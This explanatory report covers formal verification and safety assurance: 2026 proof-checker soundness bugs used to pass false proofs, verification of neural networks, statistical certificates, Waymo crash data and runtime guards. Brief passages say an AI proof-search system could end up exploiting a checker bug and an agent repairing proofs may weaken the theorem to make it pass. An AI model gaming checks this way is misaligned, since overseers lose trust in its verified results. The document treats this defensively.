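If a proof checker is sound, the reliability of a proof's author doesn't matter, but in the summer of 2026 people found several ways to get a false proof accepted. Lean (2026) announced on 22 July that Patrick Hulin, with help from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, had found a bug in its kernel. A malicious program running alongside the kernel could make it accept a proof of False, a contradiction from which any statement follows. The bug did not affect people who used comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs that may have been written to deceive.

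Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. The disproof exploited a more serious bug, in how the kernel handled a complicated kind of data type. According to the postmortem skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False on 28 July. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report.

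Comparator did not protect against this bug. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that Kumar's disproof also passed Nanoda, an independently written checker for Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual reason for using a second checker, which is that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to occur in another. According to the notes that Lean (2026) released with the fix, Nanoda did not have the same bug but had one of its own, and the disproof exploited both.

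Here someone deliberately combined two unrelated bugs in a single proof, whereas the coincident failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment were unplanned. An ordinary mistake would probably not get past both checkers. But an AI system that tries thousands of proofs until one is accepted could end up with one that exploits a bug, even if nobody intended that.

Rocq had similar trouble. It normally accepts a recursive function only if the function is certain to finish, because a function that could define its result as its own result plus one would produce a number equal to its own successor, which is a contradiction. OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* described a flaw in the termination check that let through such a contradiction, and listed a fix as proposed but not yet merged. In August, Red Hat (2026) recorded a second flaw in the same check.

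Other false proofs bypass the kernel. Lean lets users settle some questions by running compiled code, which is fast but also requires trusting the compiler. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that extracts part of a text. For a very large position, the function's logical definition in Lean gave an empty result, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem, and the list for this one included an extra assumption that the compiled code was right.

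Anthropic took two such precautions when Claude wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a comparator confirmed that its statement matched the one in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics. Software developers can easily check which axioms a proof uses, but most software has no independently written specification to compare with.

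Checker bugs are alarming but relatively easy to recover from. Once the developers repair the checker, anyone can recheck old proofs, and those that did not depend on the bug will normally still pass. Rechecking does not expose a wrong specification, because a valid proof that the software meets that specification will pass every checker.

### A verified compression program

The code around a proved part of a program can fail too. In early 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved parts of it in Lean. They proved, among other things, that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes removing the theorems and documentation and having a Claude agent attack the program. Sixteen fuzzers ran it more than 105 million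 times in about 19 hours.

They found no memory errors in the verified code but found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code every Lean program relies on. To store n bytes of data, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. A 156-byte archive can falsely list the size of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. Adding 24 makes the sum wrap round to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read far more data into them. The overflow in binary search was the same kind of mistake.

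The agents had not proved anything about the part of lean-zip that reads archives, where a false size could also make the program run out of memory and crash. Both faults were outside the proved code, like most of the faults in CompCert and the three distributed systems.

### Repairing proofs

Even a sound proof that a program meets a good specification covers only one version of the program, and repairing seL4's proof by hand after a change could take a person-year. If AI can make these repairs with little human labor, developers could keep proofs up to date for software that changes every week.

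Two examples are encouraging. Ochem gave an AI agent his old SPARK code, whose proof had stopped working, and found that the specifications and reasoning already written into the code made the agent particularly effective. This was a single case, and his company sells the SPARK tools. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes earlier proofs about Signal's code that run automatically with every change and report an error if it breaks a proved property. These proofs cover only a core part of the code, but Signal's own engineers can maintain them.

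A proof about a binary needs repair more often than a proof about source code, since a new compiler may produce different instructions from the same source. An agent that repairs proofs automatically may weaken the theorem, because that is often the easiest way to make a failed proof pass. The agent should therefore need a person's approval to change the specification.

### Would a certification authority accept such a proof?

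DeepMind's researchers hope their method will extend to medical devices and power grids. None of these projects involved control software for aircraft, reactors or cars, so they set no precedent for approving AI-written proofs in those industries.

The aviation rules do not obviously rule out proofs written by AI. DO-333 requires developers to justify a method's soundness and the assumptions behind each proof, and neither depends on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. Under DO-178C, developers have to show that a tool is dependable if it replaces a verification step and nobody checks its output. A proof checker would need that evidence, and the summer's bugs would make it harder to provide. The language model might not need it, because the checker examines everything the model writes.

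## What can be proved about a neural network?

A trained neural network is a program with a simple structure. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to each sum, and passes the output to the next layer. A proof about a loop can build on the programmer's reason for writing it that way, but nobody has such a reason for each weight, because a training procedure set them. A verification tool can still follow the network's steps without knowing why any weight has its value.

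Researchers usually try to prove that a network's output stays in a given safe set for every input in a given region. For a network that warns one aircraft about another, the region might contain every encounter in which the other aircraft is near and straight ahead, and the safe set might contain every answer except "no conflict". For an image classifier, the region might contain every picture that differs from one photograph of a stop sign by at most a small amount in each pixel, and the only safe answer would be "stop sign". Researchers call this second property local robustness, and they care about it because changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give a wrong answer.

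### How each unit adds cases

Many networks apply the same simple function to each sum, the rectified linear unit or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU unit leaves a positive sum z unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If a network only multiplied and added, its output would be a linear function of its input, and a tool could easily find the largest output in a region. A ReLU bends that function at zero. The network is linear again for any fixed combination of active units (z above zero) and inactive ones, but a tool may have to check many combinations. Each added unit can double the number, so n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations, and a network with 300 units has up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

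Many of these combinations can never occur. Verification tools work by ruling out large groups of them at once.

### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

Consider a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two units:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The output y is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. Suppose a tool has to prove that y is at most 1.5.

In bound propagation, the tool computes limits on the values at each layer of the network, from input to output. The simplest version uses intervals, as in abstract interpretation. Since x is between −1 and 1, each ReLU's output is between 0 and 1, and y is therefore between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the calculation treats the two units as independent when both depend on the same x and can't both be 1.

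The tool can now split the region at x = 0. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is between 0 and 1 and ReLU(−x) is 0, so y is between 0 and 1. In the other half, the two units swap roles and y has the same range. The claim holds in both halves, which together cover every input, so the tool has proved it.

This method is called branch-and-bound. The tool computes bounds for a region, discards the region if the bounds prove the claim, and otherwise splits it and tries again. It also tests individual inputs. If the claim were that y is at most 0.8, splitting would never prove it, but trying x = 1 would give y = 1 and refute it.

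Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. Instead of giving each ReLU a fixed range, a tool can place it under a sloping line. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The tool keeps track of x, so the two slopes cancel and the claim follows without a split. But the line is exact only at the ends of the range. At x = 0, it allows y to be 1, when y is really 0. These gaps accumulate across layers in a deep network, so the tool still has to split some regions or units. The tool also needs lines below each ReLU, whose slopes it can choose. Some tools search for the slopes that give the tightest final bound.

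### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

An exact solver represents the network as a set of linear equations plus one either-or condition for each ReLU. It then searches the region for a counterexample, which is an input that produces an unsafe output. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the claim.

General-purpose solvers were poor at this because they tended to split on every unit. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear problems, to handle ReLUs directly. The solver starts with values that may violate some of the ReLU conditions and repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. After it had split about 10% of the units, the bounds often determined the rest. Reluplex solved each of eight simple problems about two networks in 93 seconds or less, while two well-known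 solvers, Z3 and CVC4, solved none of them within four hours.

The networks came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had stored the advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a problem for certified aircraft computers. They replaced the table with 45 networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs in six layers. It had five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these simulations could not rule out bad advice in situations they did not cover.

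Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. The table shows five of them.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| If it is distant and much slower, the score for "clear" stays within a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In similar encounters, "clear" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
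| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Time limit reached |
| If the separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the new advice is "weak left" or "clear" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

The counterexample to the last property was a real error, and the developers planned to retrain that network. The 35 failures in the third row were acceptable, because the networks are designed to favour repeating their previous advice. The proof attempt had exposed a rule in the specification that was too strict.

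The solver's running time depended heavily on the size of the region it had to check. Katz and colleagues also asked whether the advice could change if each input moved by up to a set amount. Around one test point, the solver ruled this out in 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01, but took about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, a class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The proof uses a famous puzzle called 3-SAT. It asks whether one can choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or c", is true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check the clause:

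1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))

The result for a clause is 1 if at least one of its three variables is true and 0 if all three are false. A network can check every clause this way and add up the results, so a tool that could quickly decide what every network can output could also quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle. This argument concerns the hardest cases, and particular networks can be much easier.

### The 2026 competition

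Researchers have compared verification tools every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The main track in 2026 tested the tools on 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

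The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines sloping-line bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, by proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Three tools solved all 186 of the ACAS Xu problems, which once took days, within a limit of about two minutes each, although they ran on much faster hardware than Reluplex did.

The table gives the winner's results on five sets of problems.

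| Task of the network | Weights | Inputs that can vary | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Generating a road image and reading a distance from it | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Classifying small images, with a short time limit | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
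| Classifying small images into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The largest network in the competition had 138 million weights, but a network's number of weights is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. A tool can split an input region into small pieces when there are five inputs, but an image with 3,072 values has far too many dimensions to split this way.

The overall 94% figure also depends heavily on the choice of problems. Almost a third of the problems came from one set about classifying sentences, whose networks have only about 4,000 weights each. The winner solved 38 of 60 problems in a new set about image classifiers, which was selected to include problems that the leading tool had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds.

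Unlike a proof assistant, these tools usually do not produce a proof that a small, separate program can check, so the whole tool has to be trusted. The organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. They can usually detect a false claim of proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. To catch more errors, they include networks in which they have hidden counterexamples, and puzzles whose answers they already know. They eventually want every tool to output a checkable proof.

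That would be particularly useful for Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 solved problems. An AI coding agent wrote it over two months. The organisers recorded no wrong answers for it, but that is weaker evidence than a proof checked by a kernel.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for image classifiers that are too large for exact verification. It treats the network as a black box. To classify a picture, it adds random noise to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and runs the network on the noisy picture. It repeats this many times with fresh noise and takes the most common answer.

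Suppose the most common answer comes up with probability p, which is more than one half. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that the smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every picture within a distance

r = σΦ⁻¹(p)

A normally distributed value has probability p of being less than Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels.

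The noisy copies form a cloud around the original picture, and a fraction p of the cloud gets the common answer. An attacker who changes the picture moves the whole cloud. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the pictures that get this answer from all the others, and the original picture is σΦ⁻¹(p) from that boundary. When the changed picture reaches the boundary, half the cloud lies on each side and the vote is tied. Any other arrangement requires the attacker to move the picture at least as far.

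With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and r is about 1.16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of this size is enough to turn one value from black to white. But a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and the same change spread evenly over all of them would alter each by only 0.003, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the user estimates it by sampling. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, reasoning similar to the zero-failure rule gives 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99993. The certified radius for σ = 0.5 is then about 1.9. The chance that the sample was misleading and the certificate is wrong is up to 1 in 1,000. Three times as many samples, all with the same answer, would support the same radius and reduce that chance to one in a billion.

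The amount of computation is more of a problem, since certifying one picture can take 100,000 runs of the network. More noise gives a larger radius only while the network can still recognise what is in the picture. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network used without noise.

Other statistical methods support a weaker claim. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) recommends RoMA, a tool that estimates how often a random change of limited size to the input would lead to a wrong answer. On networks of about 300 units, where an exact count is possible, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true probabilities. They took less than 16 minutes, while the exact count took hours.

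Levy and Perl argue that formal verification is impractical for networks with more than a few thousand units, but the competition's results on image classifiers contradict this. RoMA fits a normal curve to the network's confidence scores, though Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow one. A wrong curve matters most for rare failures, as it does with the strength of beams.

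### Compact proofs from mechanistic interpretability

All these methods treat the weights as arbitrary numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from the weights what algorithm a network has learned. If they succeed, a proof could use that understanding, much as a proof about ordinary code can use the programmer's reason for writing a loop.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. They trained each one to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of all possible inputs.

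Running a network on all 64⁴ inputs (about 17 million) proves this figure, but takes roughly 140 trillion arithmetic operations. To find a shorter proof, the researchers studied the weights and found that the network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies the numbers it attends to. The largest number therefore dominates the output.

Part of this explanation made it possible to check only inputs with at most three different numbers and derive a worst case for the rest. That proof took about 34 million operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking every input, and showed that the networks were right at least 95% of the time on average. A proof that used more of the explanation took about 2 million operations but guaranteed only 70% accuracy, and some of the shortest proofs guaranteed almost none.

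The guarantees became weaker because the explanation was incomplete. Each part of the network also adds small errors with no discernible pattern. If ten parts each add an error between −1 and 1, the errors will mostly cancel in practice, but a proof that doesn't include how they combine has to allow for a total of 10. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks.

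These proofs improve on local robustness proofs by covering the network's accuracy over all possible inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which also credits the method to two later papers, presents it as a way to judge explanations of networks. A more faithful explanation should give a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof.

Proofs like these are far from possible for frontier language models. The networks in the experiment had one layer and about 8,300 weights, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights, about 20 million times as many. The proofs also relied on an exact definition of the right answer, which in this case was the largest of four numbers. There is no such definition of a good answer to most questions that people ask a language model.

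### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Most of these tools prove results about exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two processors that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different outputs from the same network. A proof that ignores rounding may fail on an actual computer, as the proof of binary search did when an addition overflowed.

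Verification tools also round their calculations, because exact arithmetic would be too slow. Reluplex measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and went back to the original equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee soundness.

Rounding caused trouble in the competition too. Earlier organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly violated a problem's constraints, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, the rules have required a counterexample to lie exactly inside the permitted region. If its output misses the unsafe set by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against another tool's proof.

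Some tools, such as PyRAT, can include rounding errors in their bounds when they run on an ordinary processor. Engineers can also leave a margin for rounding. If the output must not exceed 1.5, they can prove that it never exceeds 1.4 in exact arithmetic and separately show that rounding changes it by less than 0.1.

### Stable answers and right answers

Deciding what to prove is harder than dealing with rounding. Most proofs about image classifiers cover tiny regions around chosen pictures. One set in the competition allows a robot's indoor camera to move by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set uses networks trained to be easy to verify. One of these networks classified 84% of small test images correctly, and for 66% the leading tool could prove that the answer was correct and would stay the same if each colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps,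 the figures for the corresponding network were 57% and 35%.

The next picture from a car's camera will almost certainly lie outside the certified regions. A car could compute a new certificate for each picture, but that would show only that the classifier's answer is stable, not that it is correct, because a classifier that answers "empty road" to every picture is also perfectly robust.

Proving that a network recognizes pedestrians correctly would require a specification of which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Nobody can write that specification, which is the main reason for training a network on examples. It would have to include people in wheelchairs and people partly hidden by a parked van, but exclude a poster of a person.

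Researchers have tried to get around this by using another network as the specification. In the competition's road-image problems, a generator network produces a picture of a vehicle from five numbers, one for its distance and four for the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier joins the two networks and checks that the estimate is close to the original distance. A proof then covers every picture that the generator produces from a range of those numbers, which is much more meaningful than covering small changes to each pixel. But it doesn't cover scenes that the generator never produces, such as a vehicle lying on its side if no training picture showed one.

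A few networks have a complete specification. The ACAS networks were meant to reproduce a table, so they can be compared with it. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this for two simplified collision avoidance systems in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They ran a network on every entry in the table and stored the entries it got wrong in a smaller table that the system checks first. Networks with three to five hidden layers reproduced at least 97% of the entries. The combined system agrees with the original table at every listed point and, for horizontal manoeuvres, takes up almost a thousand times less space. The comparison does not cover situations between the listed points, which aircraft also encounter.

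### Networks inside a control loop

When a network controls a machine, engineers can sometimes specify how the machine must behave instead of what the network must output. Suppose a network steers a car that should stay within 1 metre of the centre of its lane. Let x be the car's distance from the centre, with positive values to the right. At each step the network moves the car by u metres, and the wind moves it by up to 0.1 metres either way.

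A verification tool might prove two facts about the network. When x is between 0.5 and 1, the network moves the car left by 0.2 to 0.6 metres, and when x is between −1 and −0.5, it moves the car right by the same amount. When x is between −0.5 and 0.5, it moves the car by at most 0.3 metres. After one step, a car that starts in the outer part of the lane is at most 1 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9 metres from the centre, and a car that starts in the middle part is at most 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9 metres away. A car that starts within 1 metre of the centre is therefore still within 1 metre after one step, and so after any number of steps.

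The statement that x is between −1 and 1 is a loop invariant, like the one for binary search. The proof doesn't require specifying the correct steering command for each position. It covers an unlimited period of driving and concerns something passengers care about.

Researchers have proved properties of this kind for small systems. Christensen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the simplified collision avoidance networks keep aircraft apart when the aircraft follow their advice. In one set of problems in the 2026 competition, tools had to determine whether a controller keeps a machine inside a safe set of states forever. Three tools solved all 12, proving six and refuting six. In another set, they had to determine whether a flying robot returns to a stable position. A proof that it does uses a quantity that shrinks at every step, as high − low does in binary search.

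These proofs depend on a model of the machine. The flying robot's model was a small neural network trained to imitate the robot's motion, so the proof holds for the real robot only to the extent that the model is accurate. If the wind in the steering example can move the car by 0.4 metres, the invariant fails even though the network behaves as proved.

The steering network also received the car's true position, while a real one might have to estimate it from camera images. The competition includes a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using pictures. To state a property for it, its designers had to add a generator network that turns the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers describing the surroundings, into the picture the controller receives. The proof therefore covers only generated pictures.

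## How are learned components approved for safety-critical use?

Proofs about neural networks mostly cover small networks or very small changes to an input, so manufacturers can rarely rely on them alone. Manufacturers also need evidence from testing and use, safeguards that limit the harm a network can do, and records of how developers chose the data and trained the network. Regulators are still deciding how much of each to require.

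### Why the methods for written code do not transfer

Under DO-178C, developers link every requirement to the code that implements it. The developers of a pedestrian detector can write "detect pedestrians" as a requirement, but most of the detail is in the training pictures. Whether the network treats a child on a scooter as a pedestrian depends largely on how many such children the pictures show and how people labelled them. Developers cannot identify which weights implement that part of the requirement.

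Code coverage is easy to achieve for a neural network but reveals very little about its behaviour, because it doesn't measure the weights that determine that behaviour. The program that runs a simple network is a few short loops that multiply, add and replace negative sums with zero. One or two pictures would execute every statement and produce both outcomes of the only real decision, whether a sum is negative. Those tests would meet even the Level A coverage criterion.

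A network can also perform worse when nothing in it has changed. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 5% at night, and 98% of the test pictures show daytime scenes. Its measured miss rate is

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00198

or about 0.2%. In a taxi that meets half its pedestrians at night, the rate is 2.6%, 13 times as high. Researchers call such a change in the inputs distribution shift. An engineer who knew both rates could correct for this one. But if the test pictures included no snow, nobody could calculate the miss rate in snow.

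Moving a network to another chip can change its outputs too. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) cites an experiment that ran almost 88,000 networks on five makes of chip. An AMD chip's outputs matched an NVIDIA chip's for 99.8% of the networks, and an Apple chip's matched for 85.9%. A test result therefore applies to the combination of network and chip that was tested.

Christensen and colleagues cite work that fitted some learned components, such as a network that recognises runway signs, into conventional aviation development up to Level C. They report that the standard methods are not enough at the two higher levels.

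### Counting miles without a death

Driverless cars offer a more direct kind of evidence, because a company can put thousands of them on the road and count the crashes. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, 95% confidence takes

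−ln(0.05) / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. If one person died along the way, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles, and after two deaths to about 580 million.

Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the safer cars about 44, a difference barely large enough to distinguish from chance. The paper objects that such estimates use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for fleets that have had zero to ten fatal crashes.

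Less severe harm is far easier to measure. In 2013 there were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the zero-failure rule would require only about 4 million miles without a reported injury.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American cities by the end of June 2026. This is almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Waymo compares its crashes with a benchmark for human drivers based on police records from the same areas. The benchmark excludes freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. The counts below are calculated from the rates and percentages Waymo publishes.

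| Outcome of the crash | Waymo's crashes | Human benchmark, same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |

The difference in injury crashes is much too large to be chance. Its size depends partly on an estimate that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes between human drivers, but without that adjustment Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer of them. With only three serious crashes, the true average for that distance could plausibly be as high as eight, which would still be more than 80% below the benchmark. The count may also rise, because Waymo uses the police report to classify a crash as serious and lists crashes without one as "unknown".

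The data don't show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and at the 2013 national rate human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance. Even zero deaths would therefore show only that the cars are probably no worse than average. Some types of crash are also too rare for a firm conclusion. Waymo's cars had 12 airbag crashes at intersections, compared with 241 expected from the benchmark. They had 9 head-on airbag crashes, compared with 13 expected, and this smaller difference is not statistically significant.

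An independent study supports the general result. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* describes an analysis of about 50 million Waymo miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, did the analysis. Because companies have to report even trivial contacts, the researchers counted only the crashes they judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, which were 22% of the 736 reports. On that basis, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. In Austin they had 4% more crashes, though the sample was small. The researchers could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors, which do not have to disclose comparable mileage.

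Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports several objections to Waymo's safety comparison with human drivers. Some critics say it compares cars that have expensive sensors with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so it mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. If so, Waymo's cars are no less safe for pedestrians, but they would have a smaller advantage over attentive drivers in new cars with emergency braking. Phil Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. This limits the operational design domain (the conditions under which a system is meant to work), so the record provides little evidence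 about safety on country roads or in snow.

### What a software update does to the count

Robotaxi companies update their software often, so the 271 million miles cover many versions of the program. Littlewood's cautious advice was to treat a repaired program as new and restart the count. This makes more sense for a neural network than for most hand-written code, because retraining usually changes nearly every weight and developers cannot identify which parts stayed the same.

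Waymo's fleet drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. If a company with that mileage released new software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. Over that distance, the human benchmark predicts about 63 injury crashes, of which three or four would involve serious injury or death. One month would be enough to tell whether a new version still causes far fewer injuries than human drivers. A month without a serious crash would be just enough for 95% confidence that the version is better than the benchmark. A month without a death would still be consistent with a death rate 16 times the human average.

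Confidence about deaths therefore depends on assuming that each version is at least as safe as earlier ones. Simulations and replays of recorded drives can support that assumption. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, suggest a way to track it in the safety case. An update would reopen the claims it might affect. Engineers would classify each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain, then repeat the proof, simulation or review behind any that no longer held. A persistent warning from a system in use could also reopen a claim. So far they have implemented only the pre-deployment part.

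### A proposed statistical certificate

Levy and Perl propose a statistical test that a network would have to pass before anyone used it. A regulator would first announce the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of disturbances to test, ε, such as glare up to a certain strength. The developer would then have to show that the network's failure probability stays below δ within that range. An outside assessor could repeat the test without access to the weights.

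Their example is a network that detects pedestrians for emergency braking, with δ set at 10⁻⁹ per hour. The regulator divides this allowance among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, according to how often cars encounter each. The developers collect pictures that the network classifies correctly and make many disturbed copies of each. RoMA fits its normal curve to the network's highest score for a wrong answer on each copy to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over all the pictures and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for sampling error.

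That margin puts the example's target out of reach. With n pictures and 99% confidence, it is √(4.6 / 2n), so reducing it to 10⁻⁹ takes

n = 4.6 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) = 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures

even if the network never makes a mistake. At a thousand pictures a second, the test would last about 73 million years. A target of 1 in 1,000 would take 2.3 million pictures, which is feasible. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative, and present the braking example as a proof of concept without measured results. They also do not explain how to convert failures per picture into failures per hour.

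Another problem is that the test starts only from pictures the network gets right, so it doesn't count a pedestrian the network misses in the original photograph. The certificate would limit how often glare or noise makes a correct answer wrong, but a separate test would have to measure how often the network is correct on the original pictures.

Levy and Perl also assume that the scores fit a normal curve, at least after a mathematical transformation. If the scores don't fit, the developer has to narrow the range of disturbances or count every case, which is rarely possible. Random sampling can miss a small but dangerous group of inputs. The certificate is void if conditions move outside the tested range, and the developer has to repeat the test after every material update.

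### Monitors that can overrule a network

Engineers can also design the system so that less depends on the network. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a 2025 proposal by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby for components in which developers can justify only weak trust. The rest of the design should compensate, for example with a guard that checks the component's behaviour while the system runs. The guard has to be simple enough for its developers to give strong evidence, such as a proof, that it works correctly.

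Suppose a network chooses a car's speed. The guard measures the distance to the nearest object ahead by radar and brakes if the gap is close to the car's stopping distance. For a car moving at v metres per second, with a delay of t seconds and braking at a metres per second squared, the stopping distance is

vt + v² / 2a

At 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour), with a half-second delay and braking at 8 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 10 + 25 = 35 metres. The guard is a few lines of ordinary code, and its developers could prove that it always brakes in time for a stationary object if the measurements are right.

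A guard also makes the probabilities easier to demonstrate. If the network chooses a dangerous speed once in 1,000 hours, and the guard independently fails on one such occasion in 100,000, the car is in danger once in 100 million hours. Testers could confirm the network's figure with about 3,000 hours of driving without a dangerous choice. The most demanding claim is now about the guard, and developers can support it with proof and the failure records of the guard's hardware.

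The guard also depends on assumptions. On a wet road the car might brake at only 4 metres per second squared and need 60 metres to stop, so a guard designed for a 35-metre stop would act too late. If the guard used the same camera as the network, a dirty lens could disable both. The guard could also brake for a harmless plastic bag and cause a rear-end collision, so designers have to limit false alarms as well as missed dangers.

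The design also needs a safe action for the guard to take. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a controller that supervises a robot inspecting a nuclear store. The robot slows down if the radiation exceeds a first threshold, and stops and waits for people to retrieve it if the radiation exceeds a second. In both cases the controller ignores operator commands that might override it. Stopping works because nobody is on board, whereas a guard on an aircraft has to hand control to something else that can fly it.

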